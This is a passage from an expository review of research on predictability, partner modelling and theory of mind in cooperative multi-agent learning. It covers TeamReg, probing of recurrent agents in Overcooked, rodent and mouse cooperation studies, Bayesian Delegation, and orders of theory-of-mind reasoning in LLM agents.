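An agent can also end the cycle by refusing to adjust. If agent 2 does M in every round, it is easy to predict. Agent 1's belief passes 0.6 in round 2 and keeps rising, so agent 1 does L and the pair earns 14. If both agents do M in every round, both are perfectly predictable, but they earn only 10.

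Roy, Barde and colleagues (2020), in *Promoting Coordination through Policy Regularization in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built both halves into a training method called TeamReg. Each agent's network has extra outputs that predict its teammates' actions from the agent's own observations. With two agents, agent 1 tries to maximise

expected reward − λ₁ × (agent 1's error in predicting agent 2) − λ₂ × (agent 2's error in predicting agent 1)

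and agent 2 does the same with the roles swapped. The weight λ₁ sets how hard an agent tries to predict its teammate, and λ₂ how hard it tries to be predictable. For movements, the error is the average squared difference between the predicted and the actual action. For a fixed list of actions, it is a measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from the teammate's actual ones. Agent 1 can reduce the first error by predicting better, and the second by acting more as agent 2 expects.

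As in the first design of Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, the policy doesn't take the predictions as an input, so any gain must come from how prediction shaped the policy during training. *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* also trains agents to predict their teammates but has no term for being predictable.

To motivate their method, Roy and colleagues used a small game in which two agents move along a chain only if both choose the same direction. Each step gives a reward of −1 until they reach the end. The agents learned much faster when the second one chose between "agree" and "disagree" instead of "left" and "right". But this relied on a built-in module that looked up the first agent's current choice and carried out the matching or opposite action for the second. Because the module had access to that choice, the example shows that coordination is valuable,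 but not that predictability can produce it.

The main experiments added TeamReg to MADDPG, a standard method of centralised training with decentralised execution that gives each agent its own critic. The four tasks involve simple movement in a plane:

- **SPREAD** has three agents and three landmarks. At each step the team earns 1 for every landmark that an agent occupies and loses 1 for every collision. Any agent can cover any landmark.
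- **BOUNCE** has two agents joined by a spring. They have to position themselves so that a falling ball bounces off the spring towards a target.
- **CHASE** has two agents that pursue faster prey and have to trap it against a wall or in a corner.
- **COMPROMISE** also joins two agents with a spring, but each earns reward only by reaching its own landmark. It is the only one of the four without a shared reward.

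The researchers compared plain MADDPG with a version that only predicts (λ₂ = 0) and with full TeamReg. The scores are averages over ten training runs, with standard errors:

| Task | Agents | MADDPG | Prediction only | Prediction and predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPREAD | 3 | 159 ± 6 | 183 ± 10 | 216 ± 12 |
| BOUNCE | 2 | 4.0 ± 1.6 | 3.8 ± 1.5 | 5.8 ± 1.3 |
| CHASE | 2 | 834 ± 80 | 946 ± 69 | 917 ± 90 |
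| COMPROMISE | 2 | 18.1 ± 1.1 | 12.9 ± 0.9 | 8.8 ± 0.9 |

SPREAD provides the best evidence that predictability matters. Prediction alone raised the score by 24, and adding predictability raised it by another 33. Roy and colleagues also report a significant improvement on BOUNCE, but the gain of 1.8 over MADDPG is smaller than its uncertainty of about 2.1. On CHASE, the three versions' scores are too close to tell apart. SPREAD has a team of three, however, and neither of the two-agent tasks with a shared reward shows a clear gain.

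The best weights support the same conclusion. Roy and colleagues tried 50 random settings for each method on each task, with both weights between 0.001 and 1, and kept the best. On SPREAD, the best setting had a weight of 0.29 on being predictable and 0.054 on predicting. On BOUNCE and CHASE, the weight on being predictable was 0.0026, near the bottom of the range, and the weight on predicting was 0.06.

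TeamReg seems to help mainly early in training, when agents rarely earn any reward. On SPREAD, adding the predictability term lowered the agents' prediction errors more than prediction training alone did. The errors rose again after about 8,000 episodes, when the agents began to master the task and the reward started to outweigh the other terms. Roy and colleagues suggest that being predictable makes agents' exploration more structured until they find something that earns a reward.

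This didn't work on a harder task, a simulated football game in which three agents try to score against a defender and a goalkeeper. TeamReg averaged 0.006 ± 0.003 and MADDPG averaged 0.004 ± 0.002, so neither learned to score reliably.

A second method from the same work, CoachReg, did better, averaging 0.088 ± 0.017 at football. During training, a coach that sees everything picks one of several modes of behaviour for the whole team, and each agent learns to pick the same mode from its own observations. The agents then play without the coach. CoachReg scored 7.4 ± 1.2 on BOUNCE and 31.1 ± 1.1 on COMPROMISE, and about the same as TeamReg on the other two tasks. It trains agents to recognise the same situation and switch modes together, which is closer to learning a set of conventions than to predicting each movement.

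### How people make themselves predictable

People also seem to make their actions more regular when they have to coordinate without seeing each other. *Making oneself predictable* (Vesper, van der Wel and colleagues, 2011) asked pairs of people to respond at the same moment or in close succession, without continuous information about each other's actions. Pairs whose timing varied less coordinated better. This link disappeared when two people did independent tasks and did not intend to coordinate, which suggests that regular timing helps because a partner uses it.

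*Joint Action Coordination through Strategic Reduction of Variability*, a later study by Vesper, Schmitz and colleagues, compared pairs who could see each other's movements with pairs who couldn't. People moved faster and less variably when they couldn't see their partner, and they coordinated just as accurately. The more regular movement may have made up for the missing information.

The leader of a pair may act more steadily than the follower. *How does a partner's motor variability affect joint action?* reviews studies in which two people grasp objects together, where leaders tended to make their movements less variable as a signal to the follower. The follower adapts to a steadier partner, as agent 1 does when agent 2 always does M.

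A partner's actions can vary, though, and still be easy to work with if the other person can predict them. In the same work's own experiments, a partner disturbed the participant's movements with pushes of varying strength. Highly variable pushes made participants perform worse when the order was unpredictable, but a predictable order offset the harm. Participants who had trained with variable but predictable pushes also coped better with a wide range of new ones.

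These experiments are mostly about when or how to move, and the participants already knew what to do. Two cooks with perfectly regular timing could still both reach for the onion. *Making oneself predictable in linguistic interactions* found a similar limit in conversation. People who built definitions together started their turns after more regular delays than people working alone, but their words were no easier to predict. If anything, the words were harder to predict, though the researchers think differences in task difficulty probably explain this.

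### Recent work on predictability

*Controllable Complementarity* (2025) notes that few experiments have tested how an AI teammate's predictability affects a team's results or what people prefer, even though people often say such a teammate must be predictable. Later work has only partly answered these questions.

In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), 66 people each played a cooperative game with three AI partners, without knowing which was which. They scored highest with PIP, an agent that predicts its partner's intention, most often ranked it first, and rated it the most predictable. Training an agent to predict its partner may also make the agent more predictable, perhaps because it gets in its partner's way less often. But people filled in the survey after playing, so a good score may have improved all their ratings.

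People seem to prefer teammates that vary what they do. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) compared people's ratings of AI partners in Hanabi with measures of how those partners played. When a bot that moved at random was excluded, people tended to prefer agents that used a wider variety of moves (a moderate correlation of 0.30) and agents whose moves depended more on the state of the game. An agent can vary its moves in this way and still be predictable, like a cook who looks at the pot to choose between onions and plates.

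Some methods reward predictability directly. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) penalises an agent for behaviour that is hard to compress into a short description, with a weight that trades this off against reward. It covers a single agent and leaves interaction with people to future work. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) proposes measuring how predictably a robot moves by comparing its movements with those that people demonstrate or correct. Researchers would still have to check this measure against how surprised people say they are and how well they anticipate the robot.

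An agent may also act to reveal its goal. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) calls an action legible if an observer who sees it would infer the right goal, and describes a way to reward legible actions. The observer weighs each possible goal by how likely it makes the movements seen so far, just as an agent weighs partner types.

Suppose a walker in the door game of Raileanu and colleagues could take two equally short routes to its door. One passes in front of three other doors, and the other leads only to the right one. Both routes might be equally predictable to someone who knew the goal, but the agent at the switches can work out which door to open only if the walker takes the second. When an agent's current choice is hidden, its partner can get the missing information from a legible earlier movement.

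### What predictability can cost

An agent that avoids surprising its partner may also avoid trying something better. Suppose both agents in the L, M and R example always do M, and each confidently expects the other to continue. If agent 1 switches to L, the reward rises from 10 to 14, but agent 2's prediction is wrong. If the jobs count as 0 and 1, the squared error is 1, so a weight λ₂ above 4 would keep agent 1 on M and leave both agents with the lower reward.

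Rewarding agreement can also reduce the variety of actions without improving coordination. *Making two action heads agree* (2026) studied one policy with two outputs, each turning random noise into an action, and rewarded the outputs for agreeing. Coordination rose when both outputs received the same noise. When each had its own noise, they could reduce disagreement only by narrowing their range of actions. In one setting with separate noise, only 18% of the action pairs were valid, and coordination hardly changed. Two agents that share no signal are in a similar position, although they can learn to use any differences in what they observe.

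When interests partly conflict, a predictable agent can also be easy to exploit. In the COMPROMISE task, the two agents do best if they go to one landmark and then the other. Roy and colleagues found that TeamReg often led one agent to drag its docile partner along and collect nearly all the reward. Such large imbalances occurred only when TeamReg put a high weight on predictability. Later in training, the docile agent sometimes landed on its own landmark by chance, learned that it gave a reward and started pulling toward it. The dominant agent had never learned to compromise, so the average reward fell.

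This doesn't explain the whole loss, because prediction without a reward for predictability had already lowered the score from 18.1 to 12.9. A shared reward removes the motive to exploit a teammate, but Roy and colleagues warn that an attacker who controlled one agent, or posed as a teammate, could use the same coordination to influence the others.

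## Do agents come to model their partners without being trained to?

The agents in TeamReg learned to predict each other because their training penalised poor predictions. An agent trained on reward alone might also learn to model its partner if doing so increases the reward. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes a task that seems to call for such a model. Two networks paint pixels on the same image. They earn a joint reward for the area they cover and lose some of it where their areas overlap. Each network has information about its partner's earlier turns but not about the pixels its partner is currently choosing. The researchers therefore expected a network to benefit from an implicit model of its partner's attention.

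An implicit model of the partner has no separate output that researchers could compare with the partner's choices, so they have to look for it in the network's internal state.

### How a probe works

A recurrent network's memory is its hidden state, a list of numbers it passes from each step to the next. To test whether the hidden state contains some fact about the partner, such as whether it is fast or slow, researchers let the trained agent play many games, record the hidden states and label each one with the true answer. They then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the hidden state, without changing the agent's own network.

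A linear probe gives each possible answer a score, which is a weighted sum of the numbers h₁, h₂ and so on in the hidden state:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The probe scores each answer with a weighted sum of its inputs, using different weights for each answer, and picks the answer with the highest score. A weighted sum can't do much computation, so if the probe succeeds on games it wasn't trained on, its input probably already contained the fact in a simple form.

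A probe can also score well by always giving the commonest answer. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) corrects for this by measuring how much of the remaining room for improvement a probe captures:

recovery = (probe accuracy − accuracy of the commonest answer) ÷ (1 − accuracy of the commonest answer)

If 60% of partners are fast and the probe is right 80% of the time, its recovery is 0.2 ÷ 0.4, or 50%.

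Even a perfectly accurate probe doesn't show that the agent uses the information the probe decodes. Suppose a cook's network counts the steps since the last onion went into the pot, and uses the count only to predict when the soup will be ready. Long gaps between onions suggest a slow partner, so a probe could still estimate the partner's speed from the count. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) draws the same distinction between information that a probe can decode and information that affects behaviour.

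A causal test changes the hidden state and checks whether the agent then acts differently. Researchers can push the state in the direction that the probe associates with an answer, switch off some of the network's units, or swap in part of the state from another game. Any large disturbance may change an action, so *When Does Reward Teach State?* compares each push with an equally large one in a random direction. With two agents, the game also has to continue after the change, because one altered action affects what the partner does next. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* warns that a test of a single output can miss the effect on the pair.

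### Partners that are good at different jobs

In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) looked for partner models in an agent that learned to play Overcooked. The agent has an ordinary recurrent network with 128 memory units. It learned by PPO from the reward for soups, with some extra reward early in training for steps such as putting onions in the pot. Its training included no objective for predicting its partner.

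The partners follow fixed policies and can do two jobs, preparing ingredients and serving soup. They differ in how many time steps they must wait between actions on each job. For example, a partner that waits 1 step when preparing ingredients and 9 when serving is quick with onions and slow with plates. The learning agent can't see these wait times, but it has an extra action that sets which job its partner works on.

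The partners' waits were 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 steps in training and 0, 2, 3, 8 or 10 in testing, so most of the test values were new. Across five kitchens, the agent did better than both an agent without memory and an agent trained with a single, unchanging partner. It also tended to give each partner the job that partner was faster at. For each kitchen, the researchers ran the training five times and kept the best agent, so these results describe training that went well.

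Mon-Williams and colleagues then trained probes to read the partner's speed at each job from the agent's memory. At the start of a game, the probes did no better than ones trained on random numbers, as one would expect before the agent has seen its partner do anything. Their accuracy rose as the game went on. The researchers compared three agents with memory:

| Partners in training | Can the agent set its partner's job? | How well probes recovered partner speed |
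|---|---|---|
| Varied | Yes | Best |
| One, always the same | Yes | Less well |
| Varied | No | Worst |

The last agent met the same variety of partners as the first, and its partner changed jobs halfway through so that the agent could see it do both. But probes found much less information about the partner's speed in the agent's memory. This fits the rule that a prediction is useful only if it sometimes changes what the agent does. An agent that assigns the jobs should treat a fast server differently from a slow one, while an agent that can't assign them may do nearly as well by looking at the pot and doing whatever is left. Similarly, when Mon-Williams and colleagues made the learning agent faster, it settled on a policy that didn't depend on its partner's abilities.

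The middle row complicates this explanation. That agent trained with only one partner, so it could not learn how partners differ, yet its memory contained more information about partner speed than that of the agent in the last row. Some of what the probes detected may just reflect events in the game, such as how often onions arrived. It could also reflect the agent's own orders. If an agent assigns fast servers to serve, a probe can identify them from the agent's memory of those orders alone.

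Mon-Williams and colleagues didn't edit the agent's memory to see whether its decisions would change. They suggest a related future experiment, in which an agent starts a game with the memory it had at the end of an earlier game with the same partner. If that memory contains a usable model of the partner, the agent should adapt faster than one that starts afresh.

A second experiment does provide behavioural evidence that the agent responds to its partner's abilities. The researchers replaced the partner halfway through a 600-step game. The first partner was faster with ingredients and the second was faster at serving. In all three kitchens tested, soup production picked up again after the change, and the agent moved its partner from mostly preparing ingredients to mostly serving. The agent's hidden states also came to resemble those from games played entirely with the second kind of partner.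 A fixed routine couldn't produce this switch, but a simple rule might, such as changing the partner's job whenever soup production slows.

Variety among partners seems to encourage this kind of adaptation in other settings too. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained networks with memory against a diverse set of other players. The networks had no built-in partner model, but they learned to find a best response to each player during the game. These agents were self-interested, so their adaptability also let other players extort them. Two such agents came to cooperate because each pressured the other. Agents with a shared reward have no reason to extort each other.

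The Overcooked study covers only part of what two simultaneous learners have to do. The partners never learn, so the agent has a stable target to model. The probes recover a lasting ability of the partner, but a cook who might collide with a partner at the onions needs to know the partner's next action. The agent also assigns its partner's job, so it doesn't have to predict which job the partner will choose.

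### Agents that can't see their partner

In a third experiment, Mon-Williams and colleagues took away the agent's view of the kitchen. This "blind" agent knows only its own position, the direction it is facing and what it is holding. It can still learn something about its partner indirectly. For example, if it tries to add an onion to a pot that its partner has already filled, the onion stays in its hand.

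The partners in this experiment only prepare ingredients, and they differ in how often they act at random. Six new test partners acted at random 0%, 5%, 10%, 90%, 95% or 100% of the time. The blind agent that had trained with varied partners averaged 9.43 soups delivered per game, compared with 5.8 for one that had trained with a single partner and 1.08 for one without memory.

Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that partner models emerge even in blind agents, but they base this on scores and report no probes of the blind agents' memory. The low score without memory is weak evidence, because a blind agent without memory can't keep track of its own work, let alone its partner's. The gap between 9.43 and 5.8 is more interesting, but it has two possible explanations. The agent may recognise a poor partner and do more of the work itself, or it may have learned one cautious routine that works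 fairly well with anyone. The blind agents of Tessera and colleagues scored about 9 in a guessing game by following a convention, which shows that an agent can do well without tracking its partner.

Other researchers explicitly train agents to model their partners instead of leaving them to learn this unaided. The agent in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* has a module trained to estimate where an unseen partner is, based on how far the partner could have moved since the agent last saw it.

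### Reading a partner's goal from memory

Calvin Cao's *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* (2026) describes a small experiment on something closer to predicting a partner's choice. Two agents start at the bottom of a nine-by-seven grid and have to reach goals at the top through three corridors. Each knows only its own goal, and they lose reward if they collide in a corridor. To avoid collisions, an agent has to work out from its partner's movements which corridor the partner is heading for.

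Cao trained a probe to read the partner's corridor from the agent's memory. The probe's F1 score, a measure of accuracy averaged over the three corridors, has a maximum of 1. It rose from 0.344 at the start, about the level of random guessing, to 0.903 by step five.

The rise shows that the memory contained information about where the partner was going, but it may not be evidence of much inference. After five steps, the partner has usually moved some way towards its corridor where the agent can see it, so a probe given only the partner's position might have done about as well.

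*IRumAI* (2026) describes a probe that predicts an opponent's hidden cards from the internal state of a network that plays Indian rummy, a competitive card game. The probe's 13 best guesses included 47.2% of the opponent's cards, 9.9 percentage points more than a method that only ruled out cards already in view. The network had therefore kept some information from how the opponent played, perhaps from which cards the opponent picked up.

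Cao also tested for causation by pushing the agent's memory, during a live game, in the direction that the probe associated with a particular corridor. The probabilities of the agent's next action shifted slightly, but the agent kept to its course. Only the push for the right-hand corridor had a larger immediate effect than a random push, at just 1.35 times the size.

This doesn't prove that the agent ignored its partner's goal. Suppose part of its memory consists of two numbers, x and y. Let s be 1 if the partner is going right and −1 if it is going left, and let n be something unrelated, such as the agent's distance from its own corridor. If x = s + n and y = n, a probe can recover the partner's goal perfectly by computing x − y. If the agent's next action depends on x + y, which equals s + 2n, then the partner's goal affects the action. But a push in the probe's direction raises x and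 lowers y by the same amount, so x + y and the action stay the same.

Cao thinks something like this is the most likely explanation. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports a related problem. Probes trained without regularisation (usually a penalty on large weights) tend to find directions that predict well but don't steer the network as they should.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a single player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained probes to read the agent's plans for individual squares. When they added the probes' directions to the agent's memory, both its plan and its later behaviour changed. Cao suggests that his own test was harder because a choice of corridor is further removed from any single action than a plan for one square.

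*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports another failure. A readout of the model's internal state predicted fairly well how committed it was to an action. But pushing the state towards a chosen action produced that action in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push. The researchers knew of no direction that would reliably steer this model, so they couldn't check whether their method could work.

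Both of Cao's agents run on the same network, which further complicates his result. Each agent can, in effect, predict its partner by working out what it would do itself. Cao considers this a serious problem for research on theory of mind, because what looks like an inference about the partner may be a by-product of the shared weights. He plans to train the agents separately.

He also tried the method on ready-made Overcooked agents. Pushing an agent's memory towards its representation of a dish lowered the team's score by 20 points, the value of one soup. But these agents compress the whole kitchen into 64 numbers with no spatial layout, so he couldn't tell where the altered memory placed the dish or which player it represented as holding it.

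### Switching off the units that track a partner

*Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger causal evidence. The study, from Weizhe Hong's laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, compares pairs of mice with pairs of artificial agents on similar tasks. The agents have separate networks, so shared weights can't explain the results.

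Each agent moves around its own half of an arena and can see the other. Both have to press a switch (called a "nose poke" after the mouse version of the task) within two time steps of each other and then collect water. The reward is 4 for each success, with a penalty of 0.5 for each press without the partner and 0.1 for each step. The switches move between trials, so the agents can't succeed by timing alone. Trained agents learned to wait or step back when their partner was still far from its switch.

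Jiang and colleagues identified two groups of units in the trained networks. "Hold" units become more active when the agent is near its switch and the partner is far away. "Proceed" units become more active when both are close. The researchers then switched off up to 20 units in each network:

- Without hold units, the agents pressed about as often as before, but more of their presses came when the partner wasn't ready.
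- Without proceed units, they pressed 73% less often, with no increase in badly timed presses.
- Without the same number of random units, they did almost as well as before. This remained true when the researchers removed enough random units to account for as much of the network's activity as the hold or proceed units.

The two groups have different effects that match what they respond to, which is good evidence that the agents used information about their partner. Agents that couldn't see their partner during training never learned to coordinate. *Predictive pursuit emerges in high-dimensional recurrent neural networks* applies the same kind of test to networks that chase a moving target, and finds a causal link between successful pursuit and the units that track the target's direction.

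But the hold and proceed units track the partner's current position. With a window of two time steps, an agent can often wait until it sees its partner arrive and then press, without predicting anything. Two cooks who reach for the same onion at once can't do this, because neither sees the other's move before acting.

The mice had to poke their noses into two ports within 0.75 seconds of each other to get water. After training, 76% of pairs did this more often than expected by chance. The pairs coordinated less well when the researchers replaced the transparent divider between them with an opaque one. Jiang and colleagues also recorded neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region involved in social decisions. With the opaque divider, the share of neurons that tracked the partner's position fell by 76%, compared with 23% for neurons that tracked the mouse's own position. Mice with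 a larger share of partner-tracking neurons also cooperated better.

Silencing the region for one second before a poke made success less likely, while silencing it afterwards made no difference. The silencing affected all kinds of neurons in the region, so the mouse experiment doesn't isolate the ones that track the partner. In the artificial agents, the researchers could target particular units.

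### Rats that stop looking

Shukla, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Cooperative Behavior Assay in Rats Reveals Distinct Social Coordination Strategies*, found behaviour in rats that looks more like prediction. Two rats run on separate mazes, each with three reward wells, and get milk only when both poke their noses into matching wells at the same time. They compared ordinary rats with rats that lack the *Fmr1* gene, which are used to model Fragile X syndrome, a condition linked to autism.

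Both kinds of rat could succeed if one watched where the other went and followed. With training, the ordinary rats relied less on looking at each other and more often moved to the next well at almost the same moment. Rats without the gene kept relying on the follower seeing the leader, and they matched less often. They did as well as ordinary rats when they worked with a computer program that chose the wells, so their difficulty seems to be coordinating with another rat.

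Shukla and colleagues interpret the simultaneous moves as a predictive strategy, but a convention could also produce some of them. Later in training, the best plan was to visit all three wells in rotation, and two rats that have learned the same order can move together without predicting each other's next choice. Convention can't be the whole explanation, since the rats did worse when an opaque barrier blocked their view.

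The same study simulated the task with simple learning agents. "Partner-aware" agents received their partner's location as an input, and "partner-unaware" agents didn't. After 200 training episodes, the aware pairs reached about 70% of the best possible number of matches, while the unaware pairs did worse than agents that chose at random. Because the aware agents were given this information, the simulation doesn't show that agents develop awareness on their own. One agent in each pair moved first, so an aware partner could see its new location and only had to copy it. The two cooks have to choose before either can see what the other has done.

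## How much theory of mind does cooperation need?

An agent can track its partner's position without representing what its partner wants or knows, as the switch-pressing agents of Jiang and colleagues did. Theory of mind begins when an agent explains its partner's behaviour by the partner's goals or beliefs. Partner models can differ in how much of this they include, and comparing them in the same kitchen can show what each addition lets an agent predict.

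### From counting actions to tracking beliefs

Two agents cooking together share a pot, a shelf of onions and a stack of plates. One has gone to the onions on seven of its last ten trips and to the plates on the other three. If the other agent predicts from these counts alone, it gives the onions a probability of 0.7 for the next trip, whatever is happening in the kitchen. Keeping separate counts for when the pot is full and when it has room would make the predictions more accurate, but the agent would first need several examples of each situation.

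A model of the partner's goals can predict what the partner will do without such examples. If someone moves the onions to the other end of the kitchen while both cooks watch, the counting agent still expects the partner to head for the old shelf. An agent that knows its partner wants an onion expects it to walk to the new place, although it has never seen the partner go there.

Now suppose the agent moves the onions back while the partner is in the storeroom. The partner still wants an onion but will go to the wrong end of the kitchen. To predict this, the agent has to keep track of where its partner thinks the onions are, separately from where it knows they are. It can then fetch an onion itself instead of relying on a partner that will come back with nothing. Psychologists use stories like this, in which someone looks for an object that another person has moved, to test whether young children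 understand that a belief can be false.

The richest of these models includes what the partner believes about the agent's beliefs. Suppose the partner drops the last onion into the pot while the agent is outside, and doesn't notice the agent watching through the window. The two useful jobs left are getting a plate for this soup and getting an onion for the next one. The agent knows that the partner knows the pot is full, but can't predict from that alone which job the partner will choose. However, the partner thinks the agent still believes the pot needs an onion and will go to fetch one. The partner will therefore get the plate, and an agent that works this out can safely fetch the onion.

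In *Emergence of Theory of Mind Collaboration in Multiagent Systems*, Yuan, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained agents with models of this last kind. Each agent has private information. It keeps a belief about its partner's private information and an estimate of what its partner believes about its own. During training, partners reveal their beliefs so that each agent can correct its estimate, but afterwards an agent sees only its partner's actions. If two actions advance the task equally well, the agent can pick the one that gives its partner more information.

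In a kitchen game and a scheduling game, these agents did better than comparable agents without such beliefs. They didn't beat COMA, a method with a centralised critic, at scheduling, perhaps because precise beliefs about a whole timetable are hard to learn. The competing methods also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of beliefs about beliefs.

### Working backwards from actions to goals

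An agent can't see its partner's goal and has to infer it. Inverse planning does this by reversing ordinary planning, which finds actions that achieve a given goal. It starts from the partner's actions and looks for a goal that would make them sensible.

Suppose the partner stands midway between the onions on its left and the plates on its right, four steps from each. It can step left, stay or step right. If it wants an onion, these moves leave it three, four or five steps from its goal. The agent assumes that its partner chooses each move with a probability proportional to e^(−β × steps remaining), where β measures how reliably the partner picks the best move. If β is 1, the probabilities are:

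| Partner's move | If it wants an onion | If it wants a plate |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Stay | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Right | 0.09 | 0.67 |

If the agent starts out thinking both goals are equally likely and sees a step to the left, Bayes' rule gives

P(onion | left) = (0.5 × 0.67) ÷ (0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.09) = 0.88

A second step to the left raises the probability to 0.98. The agent learns nothing if the partner stays where it is, or if the partner steps left when both the onions and the plates are on that side. An agent that expects erratic behaviour learns less. With β at 0.2, the first step raises the probability to only 0.60.

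Someone has to specify how each of Albrecht and colleagues' partner types behaves. With inverse planning, a planner derives this behavior from the partner's goal, so the agent can interpret its partner's movements in a kitchen it has never seen. The agent still needs a list of possible goals and a realistic model of what its partner can do.

### Inferring who is doing which job

*Too Many Cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses inverse planning in a method called Bayesian Delegation. The agents see the whole kitchen and share a reward, but they never train together or communicate. They know the jobs each recipe requires, such as chopping a tomato and putting it on a plate.

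Each agent keeps a probability for every allocation of jobs. With two agents and two jobs there are four allocations, because the agents can divide the jobs in two ways or work together on either one. Each agent updates these probabilities after every step, as the agents in Albrecht and colleagues' work update their probabilities for partner types.

Inverse planning gives the probability of each action under each allocation. The starting probabilities are higher for jobs that the agents can finish quickly and zero for jobs that they can't begin yet. Each agent then acts on the most probable allocation.

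An agent also judges its own actions as an outsider would, ignoring what it privately intends. Both agents therefore apply the same calculation to the same history, and their estimates tend to converge, though some randomness in planning can leave small differences. If they agree on who does which job, they can't both take a job assigned to only one of them.

If the agents have different jobs, each predicts the other's path and plans around it. If they have the same job, each plans for both of them and carries out its own part, which lets them pass food across a counter.

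Wang and colleagues tested teams of identical agents on three recipes in three kitchens, with 20 runs of each combination and a limit of 100 steps. A "reversed move" is an action that undoes the previous one, such as stepping right after stepping left.

| Agent | Steps, two agents | Steps, three agents | Reversed moves, two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 | 1.0 |
| The same, but never updates | 37.6 | 41.3 | 2.6 |
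| The same, but all allocations start equal | 50.4 | 56.8 | 5.3 |
| Never works on a job together | 71.6 | 67.2 | 13.1 |
| Takes its quickest job, ignores partner | 71.1 | 75.9 | 17.2 |

With two agents, a sensible first guess about who should do what helped more than learning from the partner's actions. The version that never updates its guess was only 2.3 steps slower than the full method, a difference close to its margin of error. The version that updates but starts with equal probabilities was 15 steps slower.

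Updating mattered more with three agents. It also helped when two agents, separated by a kitchen counter, had to make a salad that they could assemble in three different orders. Neither could finish it alone, so agents that didn't update failed unless they happened to choose the same order.

The agents in the last two rows can't plan to do a job together, so they fail in the divided kitchen, which makes up a third of the tests. This makes Bayesian Delegation look better than it would in an ordinary kitchen. When each kind of agent worked with the other four kinds, Bayesian Delegation averaged 48.3 steps and the version that never updates averaged 50.0.

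Lim, Tio and Ong (2020), in *Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind*, tested a similar idea with 111 people. Each person played 500 steps in each of five kitchens, with either another person or one of two kinds of planning agent. One kind chose jobs by their value and distance. The other did the same but also used Bayes' rule to infer its partner's job, and gave up a job if the partner seemed to be doing it and was closer. A soup earned 150 points, minus one for every step since the order arrived.

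People scored about 122 points more with the inferring agent than with the plain one (95% confidence interval 70 to 174), and pairs of people scored highest. In simulations without people, replacing one of two plain agents with an inferring one added 27 points, and replacing the other added another 61. For comparison, two plain agents averaged between 131 and 998 points, depending on the kitchen. The relative gains were largest where jobs were far apart or the route was long, so a duplicated trip wasted the most time.

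The agent in this study infers only its partner's current job. Lim and colleagues point out that the agent's rule amounts to leaving a job to whoever is closer. They didn't test an agent that relied on distance alone, so some of the gain may have come from that rule rather than from inferring the partner's intention.

Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, gave an agent separate beliefs about the world and about what its partner believes. Active inference is an approach in which agents choose actions that they expect to bring preferred observations and reduce uncertainty. The study has two tasks on a three-by-three grid, with the agents planning three steps ahead:

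- **Collision avoidance.** Two agents have to swap opposite corners. Without theory of mind, both took the shortest path through the centre and got stuck there permanently. When one agent had theory of mind, it predicted its partner's path and went round.
- **Foraging.** Both agents know of an apple in one corner and are equally far from it. Without theory of mind, both went there and only one could eat. With it, one agent left the known apple to its partner, searched elsewhere and found another.

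These are demonstrations with only one run per condition. The agent with theory of mind already knew its partner's goal, and each agent had its own preferences instead of a shared reward. Both began with the same knowledge, so predicting the partner's first moves didn't require an understanding of false beliefs. Pitliya and colleagues left tests of two agents with theory of mind to future work.

### Does deeper reasoning pay?

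Researchers describe how deeply an agent reasons about its partner by its order of theory of mind. An order-0 agent treats its partner as part of the environment. An order-1 agent assumes its partner is order 0, predicts the partner's action and chooses the best response. An order-2 agent does the same for an order-1 partner, and so on.

In the L, M and R example, an order-0 agent does the shared job M because that is the better choice when it knows nothing about its partner. An order-1 agent expects its partner to do M, so it does its other job. An order-2 agent expects its partner to do the other job, so it does M, like the order-0 agent.

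A pair with one order-0 agent and one order-1 agent therefore divides the work and earns the full 14, as does a pair with one order-1 agent and one order-2 agent. But two order-1 agents leave M undone and earn 8. Two order-2 agents both do M and earn 10, no more than two agents that don't reason about each other.

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, found this pattern in language-model agents that reasoned at fixed orders of theory of mind. The agents played four games. In the first, they earn points by choosing different options. In the next two, they cross a grid without blocking each other, and the second grid is so narrow that one of them has to step aside. The fourth is Overcooked.

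| Orders of the two agents | Points for choosing differently (maximum 75) | Steps, first grid (limit 30) | Steps, narrow grid (limit 30) | Steps, Overcooked (limit 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 23.4 | 30.0 | 96.4 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 29.7 | 30.0 | 83.5 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 28.2 | 30.0 | 95.0 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 6.0 | 8.1 | 44.2 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 48.9 |

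The agents in the first game saw only their partner's previous choice. When they saw a full count of its choices instead, the badly matched pairs still averaged no more than 22 points.

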